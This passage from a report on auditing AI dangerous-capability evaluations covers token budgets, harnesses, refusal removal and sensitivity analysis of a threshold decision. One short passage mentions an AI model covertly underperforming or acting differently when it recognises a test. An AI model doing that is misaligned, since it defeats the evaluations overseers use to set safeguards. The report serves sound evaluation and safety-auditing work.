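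TerminalBench's typical budget was already close to the maximum in the study, which left little room to see a gain in the third column. The fourth column shows that all six models were still improving when the budget ran out. The FrontierMath figure is rough, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gains varied a lot between models.

In cybersecurity, the gains at large budgets matter more directly for threshold decisions. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that success rates rose by about the same amount with every doubling of tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The two organisations used private tasks and too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, but the newer models clearly made better use of large budgets than the older ones.

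AISI also expresses this as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the threshold were one working day, these models would fall below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

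Longer tasks need more tokens, which explains much of this. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are usually the most relevant to testing for dangerous capabilities.

A curve from one set of long runs isn't quite the same as a curve from separate runs at each budget. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) points out that an agent may plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and recommends telling agents their budget and how evaluators will score them. METR doesn't know how large the effect is. An auditor can check by comparing a few separate runs at a small budget with the low-budget end of the curve from the long runs.

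### Where extrapolation fails

Suppose a model solves 30% of 200 tasks within 1 million tokens and 45% within 10 million. A straight line through those points is:

score = 30 + 15 × log₁₀(budget / 1 million)

The line reaches 60% at 100 million tokens. If the cut-off is 60%, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would put the model well below it, while an attacker who used 100 million might have a model that meets it.

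The prediction is imprecise because the 15-point gain, measured with one attempt at each of 200 tasks, has a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 20 points. Even if the 45% is exactly right and the line stays straight, the model could reach the cut-off anywhere from about 56 million to 316 million tokens.

The line may also bend. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the end of the curve from the last doubling of the budget:

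slope at the cap = [score(cap) − score(cap / 2)] / log₁₀(2)

In the example, the model would have solved 40.5% at 5 million tokens, so the slope is 4.5 / 0.301, or 15 points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak if the slope is below 1 point, which is hard to establish on a small test. A slope below 1 means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. On a 200-task test with one attempt per task, that means no new successes, a result still compatible with a true slope of about 5 points.

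Curves can flatten for several reasons, only some of which are limits of the model. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, perhaps because models have little way to check medical advice. Astra's curve on ExploitBench is flat because the test has no harder tasks left. The model scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) found, in experiments on competition mathematics and similar reasoning tasks, that training a model to reason within a fixed token limit improves its performance within that limit but reduces its gains from going beyond it. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that the gain from extra tokens measured on one model will hold for its successor.

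Flattening can also mean that the evaluator is spending the budget badly. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up a program, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. These problems have no final answer, so the researchers compared the best solutions at different budgets and converted the results to Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing.

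The baseline is an agent that uses extra budget only to make more independent attempts and keeps the best one. On this scale, it gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, whatever the problem. Suppose one agent makes ten attempts and another makes one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first agent wins 10 times out of 11. Those are odds of ten to one, which equal 400 points.

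Several agents beat that rate at first by building on their own earlier work. At the largest budgets, all four were below it in the pooled results, so further tokens would have helped more in a new session. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens among three sessions. This scored 264 points higher than one long session, enough to win about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten short ones. An evaluator whose long run stalls should try a few fresh starts before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

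Extrapolating from small token budgets can also miss later gains. No model AISI tested completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated network attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A plot of completed attacks at budgets up to 10 million tokens would have been flat at zero, with no trend to extrapolate. Counting how many of the attack's 32 steps the model completed would have shown progress at much smaller budgets.

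Before fitting any line, an auditor should find out why the failed attempts ended. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness. If a model scores 45% and half of its failures ran out of time, extra time on those attempts could add at most 27.5 points. The other failures would need a different approach or another try.

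### Changing the harness

Buchanan and colleagues also tested the same models in different harnesses. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a simpler harness. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long, because Codex had mainly made the models faster. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

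In February, METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own default harnesses and in Claude Code and Codex, the products the models' developers had built for them. The models did no better in the specialised products. This may be because METR has generally allowed enough tokens for success rates to level off, and a faster harness helps little when the budget isn't tight.

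Some harness effects probably have causes other than speed. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One harness was a plain loop of thinking and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before starting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between the best and worst harness, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6.

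The 28-point gap excludes runs that hit a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as wrong. The plain loop also had different web tools from the other two harnesses, so some of the difference may come from the tools rather than from how the work was organised. On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from the structured harnesses, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Evaluators therefore can't count on the harness mattering less as models improve.

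Feedback is also part of the harness, and the right amount depends on the threat. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 when it wasn't. The smaller gain is the better guide for a laboratory test, because novices at the bench don't find out immediately whether a step worked, as hackers do.

### Removing refusals and fine-tuning

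Unlike better prompts and harnesses, fine-tuning changes the model itself, and public evidence on how much it adds to dangerous-capability scores is limited. An older result suggests how much combined elicitation efforts can raise scores. Starace cites 2025 work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot.

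For Astra, the closest evidence comes from OpenAI's helpful-only version. Removing refusals raised the score on the coronavirus test from 0.42 to 0.45, closing 9% of the distance to the cut-off. On the test of viruses and bacteria evolving together, it reduced the error from 13.13 to 12.58, closing 15% of the distance to the cut-off. On the protein SHP2, the helpful-only version did slightly worse.

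These results make it unlikely that refusals explain why Astra isn't Critical in biology, but they provide little evidence about the effect of fine-tuning for the task itself. A helpful-only version refuses less often, but it may not have been trained to predict mutations any better. A well-funded team with stolen weights and its own laboratory data could try that training. Unless the developer has also tried it, an auditor should enter the effect of fine-tuning as "unknown", with a wide range.

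### How much effort is enough

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation among the things that make a result valid. The dispute is over whether proper elicitation means matching the resources of a realistic attacker or doing as much as the evaluator can.

Many thresholds describe an attacker, so it is natural to match the elicitation effort to that attacker's resources. OpenAI's High biology threshold concerns a novice, who is unlikely to run 64 agents for two days. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with a few million dollars, which a $500 test doesn't match. McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish between the right-hand end of a curve, which is informative about well-resourced actors, and the left-hand end, which is informative about everyone else.

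In cybersecurity, even an attacker with little money can afford a large token budget. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators pay far more than any one attacker because they must run many tasks several times each. A low token limit may therefore save the evaluator money without reflecting a limit that any attacker faces.

The case for maximum effort is that evaluators are bad at predicting what attackers will do. SecureBio had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its scheduled release, while attackers will have months and can share whatever works. Some thresholds also concern a model acting on its own, where there is no attacker's budget to match. But maximum effort has no clear stopping point, and it makes models hard to compare if one evaluator is richer than another. It could also trigger expensive safeguards against an ability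 that nobody could afford to use.

AISI uses a low cap of 2.5 million tokens to measure its trend in time horizons. It explains that without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The cap is reasonable for comparing models, but AISI warns that it understates what they can do, and it would be a mistake to use results under this cap to decide that a model is below a threshold.

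Evaluators have proposed several rules for choosing a budget:

- Buchanan and colleagues set a floor: a known correct solution must run reliably, with at least 1.5 times the resources it needs. This prevents impossible tests but leaves little room for a model that takes wrong turns.
- METR's 2024 protocol calls for a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. For 20 hours of expert work at, say, $100 an hour, that is $4,000, far more than AISI's runs cost.
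- AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. Too small a budget produces few successes, and too large a budget pays for runs that have already gone wrong.
- AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether the model still solves harder tasks when the budget grows.

The lowest cost per success is a good guide to what a sensible criminal would spend, but it can be too low for a threshold decision. A state agency that needs to break one particular system won't stop just because the next success costs more than the last.

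Another possible stopping point is what METR (2026) calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent improves a result only as much as a person would for the same money. Beyond that budget, a buyer would do better to hire someone. METR illustrates the idea with NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model quickly. The horizon works less well for weapons, because a terrorist group can't advertise for a virologist and might keep paying for tokens long after an honest company would have hired one.

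Under METR's protocol, evaluators also consider whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test. This is a good standard for prompts, tools and fine-tuning, because no budget figure measures the quality of that work. An auditor can apply it by giving an outside team a week with the practice tasks.

The two approaches can be combined. To conclude that a model is below a threshold, evaluators should use at least the budget of the richest actor the threshold covers, and keep going if performance is still rising at that point. One well-checked success on a task that represents the threshold is usually enough to conclude that the model is above it, provided the relevant actor could afford it.

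### Leaving a margin for later improvement

A model's measured ability can grow after testing even if nobody changes the model. Tokens get cheaper, people write better harnesses, and users discover prompts the evaluators missed. METR's protocol therefore adjusts the score for such changes before comparing it with the threshold. A simple version is:

adjusted score = measured score + slope × log₁₀(growth in affordable tokens) + expected gain from better methods

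The model that scored 45% at 10 million tokens had a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the price of tokens falls to a quarter before the next evaluation, the same budget will buy four times as many, which would add 9 points and bring the score to 54%. A tenfold fall in price would add 15 points and bring the score to the 60% cut-off. Better methods would raise the score further, and the harness studies suggest a gain of anything from almost nothing to more than 20 points. The slope is subject to all the uncertainty described above, so the auditor should use a range for it too.

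A developer needs a larger margin if it plans to publish a model's weights than if it will serve the model through its own website. It can test a hosted model again in three months and add safeguards, but it can't take back published weights, so the margin for those has to cover all the fine-tuning that others might do for as long as the model is in use.

The effect of extra tokens also depends on the kind of test. Astra's refusal-adjusted score on ProtocolQA was about 9 points below the cut-off. If extra tokens help as little on ProtocolQA as on HealthBench, they would hardly change that gap. If they help as much as on Humanity's Last Exam, where models without feedback gained about 4 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a hundredfold increase could close most of it. OpenAI could find out cheaply by running the 108 questions at several token budgets.

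No budget or margin reliably protects against a model that deliberately underperforms or behaves differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

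## Varying all the assumptions at once: global sensitivity analysis

Each check so far changed one choice and left the others alone. An auditor can't just add up the results, because the effect of one choice often depends on another. For example, extra tokens may help only in a good harness. In global sensitivity analysis, the auditor varies all the uncertain inputs together and works out how much of the variation in the result each one causes. Here the inputs are the assumptions and the result is the threshold decision. *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) traces the variance-based version to chemists in the early 1970s.

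### Twelve versions of the Astra decision

OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-6 Astra as High in biology is small enough to work through by hand. Take three inputs:

- Refusals: count them as wrong, or count them as right.
- Tests: keep all four, or drop the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI may retire.
- Rule: rate the model High if any test is above its cut-off, if more than half are, or if all are.

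These rules are the auditor's, and OpenAI has published none of its own. The example also leaves out the other evidence OpenAI weighed. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Sol and Luna as High with two warnings out of four, so "more than half" and "all" both require more warnings than OpenAI had for those models.

The three inputs give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 assumption sets, and the last three columns of the table show the 12 outcomes.

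| Tests kept | Refusals | Tests above cut-off | Rule: any | Rule: more than half | Rule: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Wrong | 2 of 4 | High | Not High | Not High |
| All four | Right | 3 of 4 | High | High | Not High |
| Two | Wrong | 1 of 2 | High | Not High | Not High |
| Two | Right | 1 of 2 | High | Not High | Not High |

Five of the 12 give High. Four of these use the "any" rule. The fifth uses the "more than half" rule, with refusals counted as correct and all four tests kept.

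### Why changing one assumption at a time misleads

Most people test a result by picking a base case and changing one assumption at a time, resetting each before changing the next. In the Astra example, the findings depend on which base case they pick.

| Starting case | Result | Change refusals | Change tests | Change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all four tests, more than half | High | Not High | Not High | Not High under "all" |
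| Right, all four tests, any | High | Still High | Still High | Not High under "all" |
| Wrong, two tests, more than half | Not High | Still not High | Still not High | High under "any" |

An auditor who started from the top row would report that all three assumptions matter, but one who started from the "any" rule would report that refusals and the choice of tests are irrelevant.

The bottom row is the most worrying because changing the treatment of refusals alone has no effect, and neither does putting the two tests back alone, but doing both makes the result High. An auditor who returned to the base case after each change would never try that combination. Nine of the 12 possible starting cases make both refusals and the choice of tests look irrelevant.

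Changing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and Paola Annoni proved this geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, so that the combinations fill a cube with one dimension per input. Someone who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that fills 79% of the square. With three it fills 52% of the cube, and with ten it fills only 0.25%, which leaves 99.75% unexplored, the figure Saltelli gives in his plain-language account, *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016).

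That figure is a little rhetorical, because no finite set of points fills a volume, however well they are spread out. The main problem is that no points fall in the corners of the cube, where several assumptions differ from the base case at once, and a threshold decision may change only there.

The habit is common even among experienced modellers. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues) found that 42% of the highly cited papers it reviewed did not properly explore the range of their inputs.

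### Dividing the variance among the assumptions

Ilya Sobol′ worked out how to divide the variance of a result among its inputs and their interactions. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) gives the main results. To apply them to Astra, we set *Y* to 1 if the outcome is High and 0 if it isn't, and weight all 12 assumption sets equally. The mean of *Y* is 5/12, and its variance is 5/12 × 7/12 = 35/144.

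Two indices describe each input *Xᵢ*:

- first-order index: *Sᵢ* = V[E(*Y* | *Xᵢ*)] / V(*Y*)
- total-order index: *Tᵢ* = E[V(*Y* | all inputs except *Xᵢ*)] / V(*Y*)

E stands for an average, V for a variance, and the vertical bar for "with these inputs held fixed". The first-order index measures how much the average result, taken over all the other inputs, moves as one input changes. The total-order index measures how much variation that input still causes, on average, when all the others are held fixed.

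For the rule's first-order index, the average result is 1 under "any", 1/4 under "more than half" and 0 under "all". The variance of those three averages is:

(1² + (1/4)² + 0²)/3 − (5/12)² = 51/144 − 25/144 = 26/144

Dividing by 35/144 gives 26/35, or 74%.

To find the total-order index of refusals, we hold the tests and the rule fixed, which can be done in six ways. In five of them, the treatment of refusals makes no difference, so the variance is 0. With all four tests and the "more than half" rule, one treatment gives High and the other doesn't, so the variance is 1/4. The average over the six is 1/24, and dividing it by the total variance, 35/144, gives 6/35, or 17%.

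| Input | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 26/35 (74%) | 32/35 (91%) |
| Refusals | 1/35 (3%) | 6/35 (17%) |
| Tests kept | 1/35 (3%) | 6/35 (17%) |

The gap between the two indices measures interactions. Refusals explain 3% of the variance by themselves but 17% when interactions are included, because they matter only when the auditor keeps all four tests and requires more than half. Someone who looked only at first-order indices would probably drop refusals and miss their interactions. Sobol′ gives a chemical example of the same mistake, in which two elements have little effect separately but compounds that contain both have a large effect.

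The first-order indices add up to 28/35, or 80% of the variance, so interactions account for the other 20%. The total-order indices add up to more than 1 because each interaction is counted once for every input in it.

An auditor can use the first-order index to decide which assumption to settle first. If OpenAI published its combination rule, the variance would fall by 74% on average, but the actual reduction would depend on the rule. The other two inputs in the example would have no effect under "any" or "all", but both would still matter under "more than half". To simplify the analysis, the auditor needs the total-order index, because, as Saltelli and colleagues show, an input has no influence anywhere only if that index is zero.

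The same method works for groups of inputs. How to treat refusals and which tests to use are both scoring choices, and together they explain 3/35 of the variance, excluding their interactions with the rule. The rule explains 26/35 by itself, and interactions between the rule and the scoring choices explain the remaining 6/35. In this example, disagreement about Astra's rating is mostly about how much evidence should trigger safeguards, which is a policy question that better measurement won't settle.

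If every assumption set gives the same decision, the decision's variance is zero and the sensitivity indices are undefined. An auditor who varied only the model version and the combination rule would have this problem with OpenAI's finding that Astra isn't Critical in biology, because no published result reached its cut-off. The auditor should then analyse the distance from the cut-off instead of the decision.

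### Sampling when there are too many combinations

With 12 cases, an auditor can list them all. Nine inputs with three options each have 19,683 combinations, and inputs such as a token budget can take any value. The auditor then has to sample. Saltelli and colleagues recommend this procedure:

1. Draw *N* random assumption sets and put them in a table, A, with one row per set and one column per input.
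2. Draw another *N* and put them in a table, B.
3. For each input *i*, make a table C*ᵢ* by copying B and replacing column *i* with the same column from A.
4. Work out the decision for every row of every table.

A, B and the C*ᵢ* for each of the *k* inputs take *N* evaluations each, so the whole procedure takes *N*(*k* + 2).

Matching rows of A and C*ᵢ* have only input *i* in common. If their results still tend to agree, input *i* must be responsible. Matching rows of B and C*ᵢ* have everything in common *except* input *i*, so any difference between their results comes from that input. In symbols, with *y* for the result of a row and *f*₀ for the average result:

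- *Sᵢ* ≈ [(1/*N*) Σ *y*(A) *y*(C*ᵢ*) − *f*₀²] / V(*Y*)
- *Tᵢ* ≈ (1/2*N*) Σ [*y*(B) − *y*(C*ᵢ*)]² / V(*Y*)

For a yes-or-no decision, the squared difference is 1 when the decision changes and 0 when it doesn't. The total-order index is therefore half the share of pairs in which the decision changes, divided by the variance. This gives a check on the hand calculation for refusals. A fresh random draw changes the treatment of refusals half the time, and that change alters the decision in one of six settings, so the decision changes in 1/12 of pairs. Half of that is 1/24, as before.

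Saltelli and colleagues suggest an *N* of a few hundred to a few thousand. With nine inputs and an *N* of 1,000, the procedure takes 11,000 evaluations. The obvious alternative, running 1,000 random sets at each of 1,000 values of an input, would take a million evaluations for a single index. A laptop can do 11,000 evaluations in seconds if each one only recomputes a decision from stored scores, but 11,000 is usually far too many if each one requires running an agent again.

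### Screening with Morris's method

A cheaper method can first pick out the inputs that hardly matter. The statistician Max Morris introduced it in 1991, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. The auditor starts from a random assumption set and changes one input, then changes a second input *without changing the first one back*, and continues until every input has changed once. This takes *k* + 1 evaluations and gives one "elementary effect" for each input:

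EE*ᵢ* = [*Y*(with *Xᵢ* moved by Δ) − *Y*(before the move)] / Δ

An input such as the harness has no natural scale, so Δ can be 1 for a switch between two options. The auditor repeats the walk from *r* random starting points, which takes *r*(*k* + 1) evaluations in total, or 100 for nine inputs and ten walks.

Each step changes only one input, but the steps start from many different combinations of input values, so the method avoids the worst fault of the usual one-at-a-time analysis. For each input, the auditor calculates the average size of the effects, ignoring their signs, and the standard deviation of the effects with their signs included. Otherwise, if the average included the signs, a harness that adds eight points with one prompt and subtracts eight with another would seem to have no effect. A large standard deviation means the effect depends on the other inputs or is nonlinear.

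In the Astra example, switching refusals from wrong to right changes the decision in one of six settings. Over all possible steps, the average effect is 1/6, or 0.17, and the standard deviation is 0.37. A standard deviation more than twice the average is a clear sign of interaction, though the method can't identify the other inputs involved. Saltelli and colleagues regard the average absolute effect as a good substitute for the total-order index when the full analysis takes too much computation.

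Tests of AI models pose an extra problem because their results vary between runs, whereas Morris designed the method for computer models that give the same output every time, as *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* points out. If repeated runs of an agent test have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and an input with no effect will appear to have an average absolute effect of about 2.3 points. An auditor can measure this noise floor by adding a dummy input that can't affect the result, such as the name of the log file, and should ignore inputs whose effects don't clearly exceed it.

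### Finding where a decision changes

An auditor often wants to know which values of an input lead to a High rating. A share of variance doesn't show this, but Monte Carlo filtering can. It sorts a random sample of assumption sets into two groups by the decision they give. The auditor then compares each input's values in the two groups. If they differ a lot, the input matters.

The usual measure is the Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions:

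*d* = max | *F*(*x* | High) − *F*(*x* | not High) |

In the Astra example, the rule is "any" in four of the five High cases and none of the other seven, so *d* for the rule is 0.8. Refusals count as right in three of the five High cases and three of the other seven, so *d* for how refusals are counted is 3/5 − 3/7, or 0.17. The choice of tests also has a *d* of 0.17.

Filtering is more useful for inputs that vary continuously. The model in the discussion of elicitation scored 45% with a budget of 10 million tokens, against a cut-off of 60%. Suppose that each tenfold increase in budget adds between 10 and 20 points, and that the budget lies between 10 million and 1 billion tokens, with equal weight on each doubling. About 48% of random draws then reach the cut-off. All of these have budgets of at least 56 million tokens, and any budget above 316 million is enough whatever the gain per tenfold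 increase. An auditor can compare these two budgets with the one available to the attacker in the threat scenario.

The method can miss interactions. Saltelli and colleagues give the example of two inputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative, where a case passes if their product is positive. Positive and negative values of each input are equally common among passes and failures, so *d* is about zero for both, although together they completely determine the result. A low *d* therefore doesn't justify dropping an input. Plotting the passing cases for two inputs at a time would reveal this pattern but can miss more complicated ones. Filtering also needs enough cases in both groups. Saltelli and colleagues report that in large models with more than 20 inputs, barely 5% of runs tend to land in the group of interest.

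### When assumptions depend on one another

Sobol′ indices assume that the inputs are independent, meaning that the choice made for one doesn't affect how likely each option is for another. Evaluation choices often break this assumption. A run with a ten-minute limit can't use 50 million tokens, and an evaluator who is cautious about refusals will probably be cautious about the combination rule too.

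Suppose the auditor believes that cautious choices go together. The rules "any", "more than half" and "all" then get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 if refusals count as right, and 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 if refusals count as wrong. Each rule still has a weight of 1/3 overall, High still has a weight of 5/12, and none of the 12 outcomes changes. But the first-order index of refusals rises from 1/35 to 9/35, while their total-order index stays at 6/35. Refusals then appear to explain more of the variance alone than with their interactions included, which makes no sense.

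The same thing happened with real data in *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which combines several measures of how efficiently organisations use AI models into one score. One measure's first-order index (0.69) was higher than its total-order index (0.48). The paper attributes this to the measure's correlation with another measure, and treats the indices as approximate.

Shapley effects avoid the contradiction. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that the auditor learns the true value of each input, one after another. Each new value explains some more of the variance, but how much depends on what the auditor already knows. The Shapley effect of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders:

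Sh*ᵢ* = average over orders of [*c*(earlier inputs and *i*) − *c*(earlier inputs)]

Here *c* is the share of variance that a group of inputs explains together. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to one, even when the inputs depend on one another. If the inputs are independent, each input's effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

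| Input | Shapley effect, independent choices | Shapley effect, cautious choices together |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 82% | 70% |
| Refusals | 9% | 20% |
| Tests kept | 9% | 9% |

The Shapley effect of refusals rises by 11 points, although refusals influence none of the 12 outcomes more than before. Knowing how an evaluator treats refusals now helps to predict which rule they use, and the Shapley effect gives refusals part of the credit for that. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) names this as a limitation, because a large Shapley effect may come from interaction or from dependence, and the number alone doesn't show which. An auditor should therefore report the outcomes as well as the effects with and without the dependence.

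*A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) estimates the Shapley effects of all *k* inputs with (*k* + 1)*N* evaluations, slightly fewer than the Sobol′ procedure needs. If the inputs are dependent, however, the auditor must draw some of them at random given the values of the others. To do this, the auditor must specify how the choices are related, which is usually harder to justify than the range for each one.

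### How to afford this with agent tests

AISI's long cyber runs cost about $10 each on average. At that price, 11,000 evaluations of a 50-task test would cost $5.5 million, and Morris screening with 100 evaluations would cost $50,000. An auditor can spend much less than either by running the agent only for choices that change its behaviour and using stored results for everything else.

The first step is a small pilot that tests every combination of a few elicitation choices. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes one on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It covered three models, each in four harnesses, on 15 retail tasks, for a total of only 180 runs. The largest harness effect was on GPT-4o, whose success rate moved from 67% to 40%, or four tasks. But when one model and harness were run again with identical settings, the success rate rose from 73%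 to 87%, or two tasks. With one run per task, noise could plausibly explain much of the largest harness effect, so a pilot needs repeated runs.

Suppose an auditor uses two harnesses, two prompts, 20 tasks and three repeats, for a total of 240 runs, or about $2,400 at $10 each. The auditor can also read the results at a smaller budget from the same logs, which doubles the number of elicitation set-ups from four to eight. The auditor should then check that no single model or harness drives the findings. Hardy and colleagues did this in their study of agent leaderboards by leaving out each pairing of benchmark and harness in turn and refitting their variance model. Their main conclusion did not seem to depend on any single pairing.

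Next, the auditor rescores the stored transcripts. Three graders, two treatments of refusals and three cut-offs make 18 ways of scoring each set-up, so the 240 runs cover 144 assumption sets. The graders would have to give at most 1,440 marks, and the auditor can calculate the results from those.

Rescoring existing model outputs can overturn a conclusion. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they inferred the structure of a prompt, then audited that ranking. The audit didn't support the full ranking. Four other results depended on undocumented choices, such as the timeout after which a slow model counted as unavailable. A developer that stores transcripts should therefore also keep timings and token counts.

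The analysis should include choices whose effects don't average out with more questions or repeats. Messing includes the scoring method and temperature among these, and advises evaluators to show how the result changes with them.

Finally, the auditor can fit an emulator, a cheap formula that predicts the score for set-ups nobody has run. A simple one for a pilot like this would be:

predicted score = *a* + *b*·*H* + *c*·*L* + *d*·*H*·*L*

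*H* is 1 for the better harness and 0 for the plain one, and *L* is the number of tenfold increases in the token budget. Suppose the pilot gives *a* = 40, *b* = 8, *c* = 6 and *d* = 4, and the cut-off is 54%. The better harness alone raises the score to 48%, and ten times the tokens alone raise it to 46%, but both together raise it to 58%, which is above the cut-off. The auditor can put this formula into the decision function and evaluate it thousands of times with very little computation.

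The analysis must also account for the emulator's own error. If the emulator predicts a score of 58% with a standard error of 5 points, there is about a 21% chance that the true score is below 54%. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends emulators only to modellers who can do enough runs to build an accurate one, and its example, a model of the strength of metals, used 1,000 runs. A pilot with eight set-ups provides only enough data to fit a very simple formula. The auditor should leave some set-ups out of the fit and use them to test the emulator's predictions.

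Developers with a large archive of varied runs can estimate first-order indices directly from it. They sort the runs into bins by the value of one input, average the results in each bin, and take the variance of the averages. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Xiao, 2025) extends this approach to models with more than 10,000 inputs and warns that bins with equal numbers of runs can bias the estimate substantially, even in large samples. If a developer always used its best harness with its largest budget, it can't separate their effects, however it bins the runs.

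### What researchers have published so far

A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no Morris, Sobol′ or Shapley analysis of a frontier developer's threshold decision, though developers may have done one internally. Researchers have published several parts of such an analysis.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) comes closest. It divides the variance of 60,112 safe-or-unsafe outcomes among six models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (another word for harnesses). The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance and the model 1.5%. The scaffold explained only about 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the benchmark explained 1.5%. Most of the rest was variation between individual answers. The small average effect of scaffolds hides some very large effects in particular cases. For a DeepSeek model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the scaffold changed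 the safety score by as much as 47.5 points.

*EO-Agents* (2026) uses a similar design on a system that proposes research ideas in Earth observation. Either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 fills each of the system's three roles (filtering, generating and judging), and the study runs all eight combinations. This separates the quality of the ideas from how high the judge tends to score.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, also uses Sobol′ indices, but applies them to model parameters rather than thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a network of linked probabilities for cyber risk, and suggests varying the probabilities at the network's starting points to see which most affect the final threshold.

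Even careful audits usually don't try every combination of assumptions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines whether academic papers misrepresent what current AI can do, reports many alternative analyses but states that it didn't test all the choices together.

None of this work analyses a complete threshold decision, including expert cut-offs and a rule for combining tests. In the Astra example, the combination rule accounted for most of the variance, so studies that analyse only the score may leave out the most important input.

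### Are the weights arbitrary?

A critic could fairly object to equal weights, since nobody believes the three rules are equally reasonable. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of the inputs. If the auditor puts 90% of the weight on "more than half" and 5% on each of the other two, the total-order index of the rule falls from 91% to 24%, while those of refusals and the choice of tests rise from 17% to 56%.

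But the table of 12 outcomes needs no weights. A reader who thinks only "more than half" is defensible can see from that column that High depends on both counting refusals as right and keeping all four tests. The auditor should publish the table, give the indices for two or three sets of weights, and rely on a ranking only if it holds for all of them.

The figure "5 in 12" is a count of assumption sets, and it would be a worse mistake to read it as the probability that Astra is dangerous, or even that it meets the threshold. The count depends on how the auditor lists the sets. Adding the rule "at least a quarter of the tests" would create four new cases, all rated High, and raise the count to 9 in 16 with no new facts about the model. Estimating the probability of danger would require evidence about attackers, safeguards and the steps between advice and harm, none of which is in the table.

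The analysis covers only the assumptions someone thought to include, which is the hardest objection to answer. Replacing "more than half" with "at least half" would give High in 8 of the 12 cases and reduce the indices for refusals and tests to zero, so the whole effect of those two inputs depends on how the auditor treats a tie.

The example also doesn't vary the cut-offs. Suppose the individual expert scores justified a cut-off of 40% on ProtocolQA as an alternative to 54%. Astra would score above 40% under either treatment of refusals, and 11 of the 12 cases with the lower cut-off would give High. With both cut-offs in the analysis, 16 of 24 cases would give High, compared with 5 of 12 using the 54% cut-off alone.

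An auditor can reduce this danger by asking people with different interests to add to the list before anyone calculates anything. Sensitivity auditing makes this search for hidden assumptions part of the method. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) applies it to indicators and rankings as well as models.

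## From test results to risk scores

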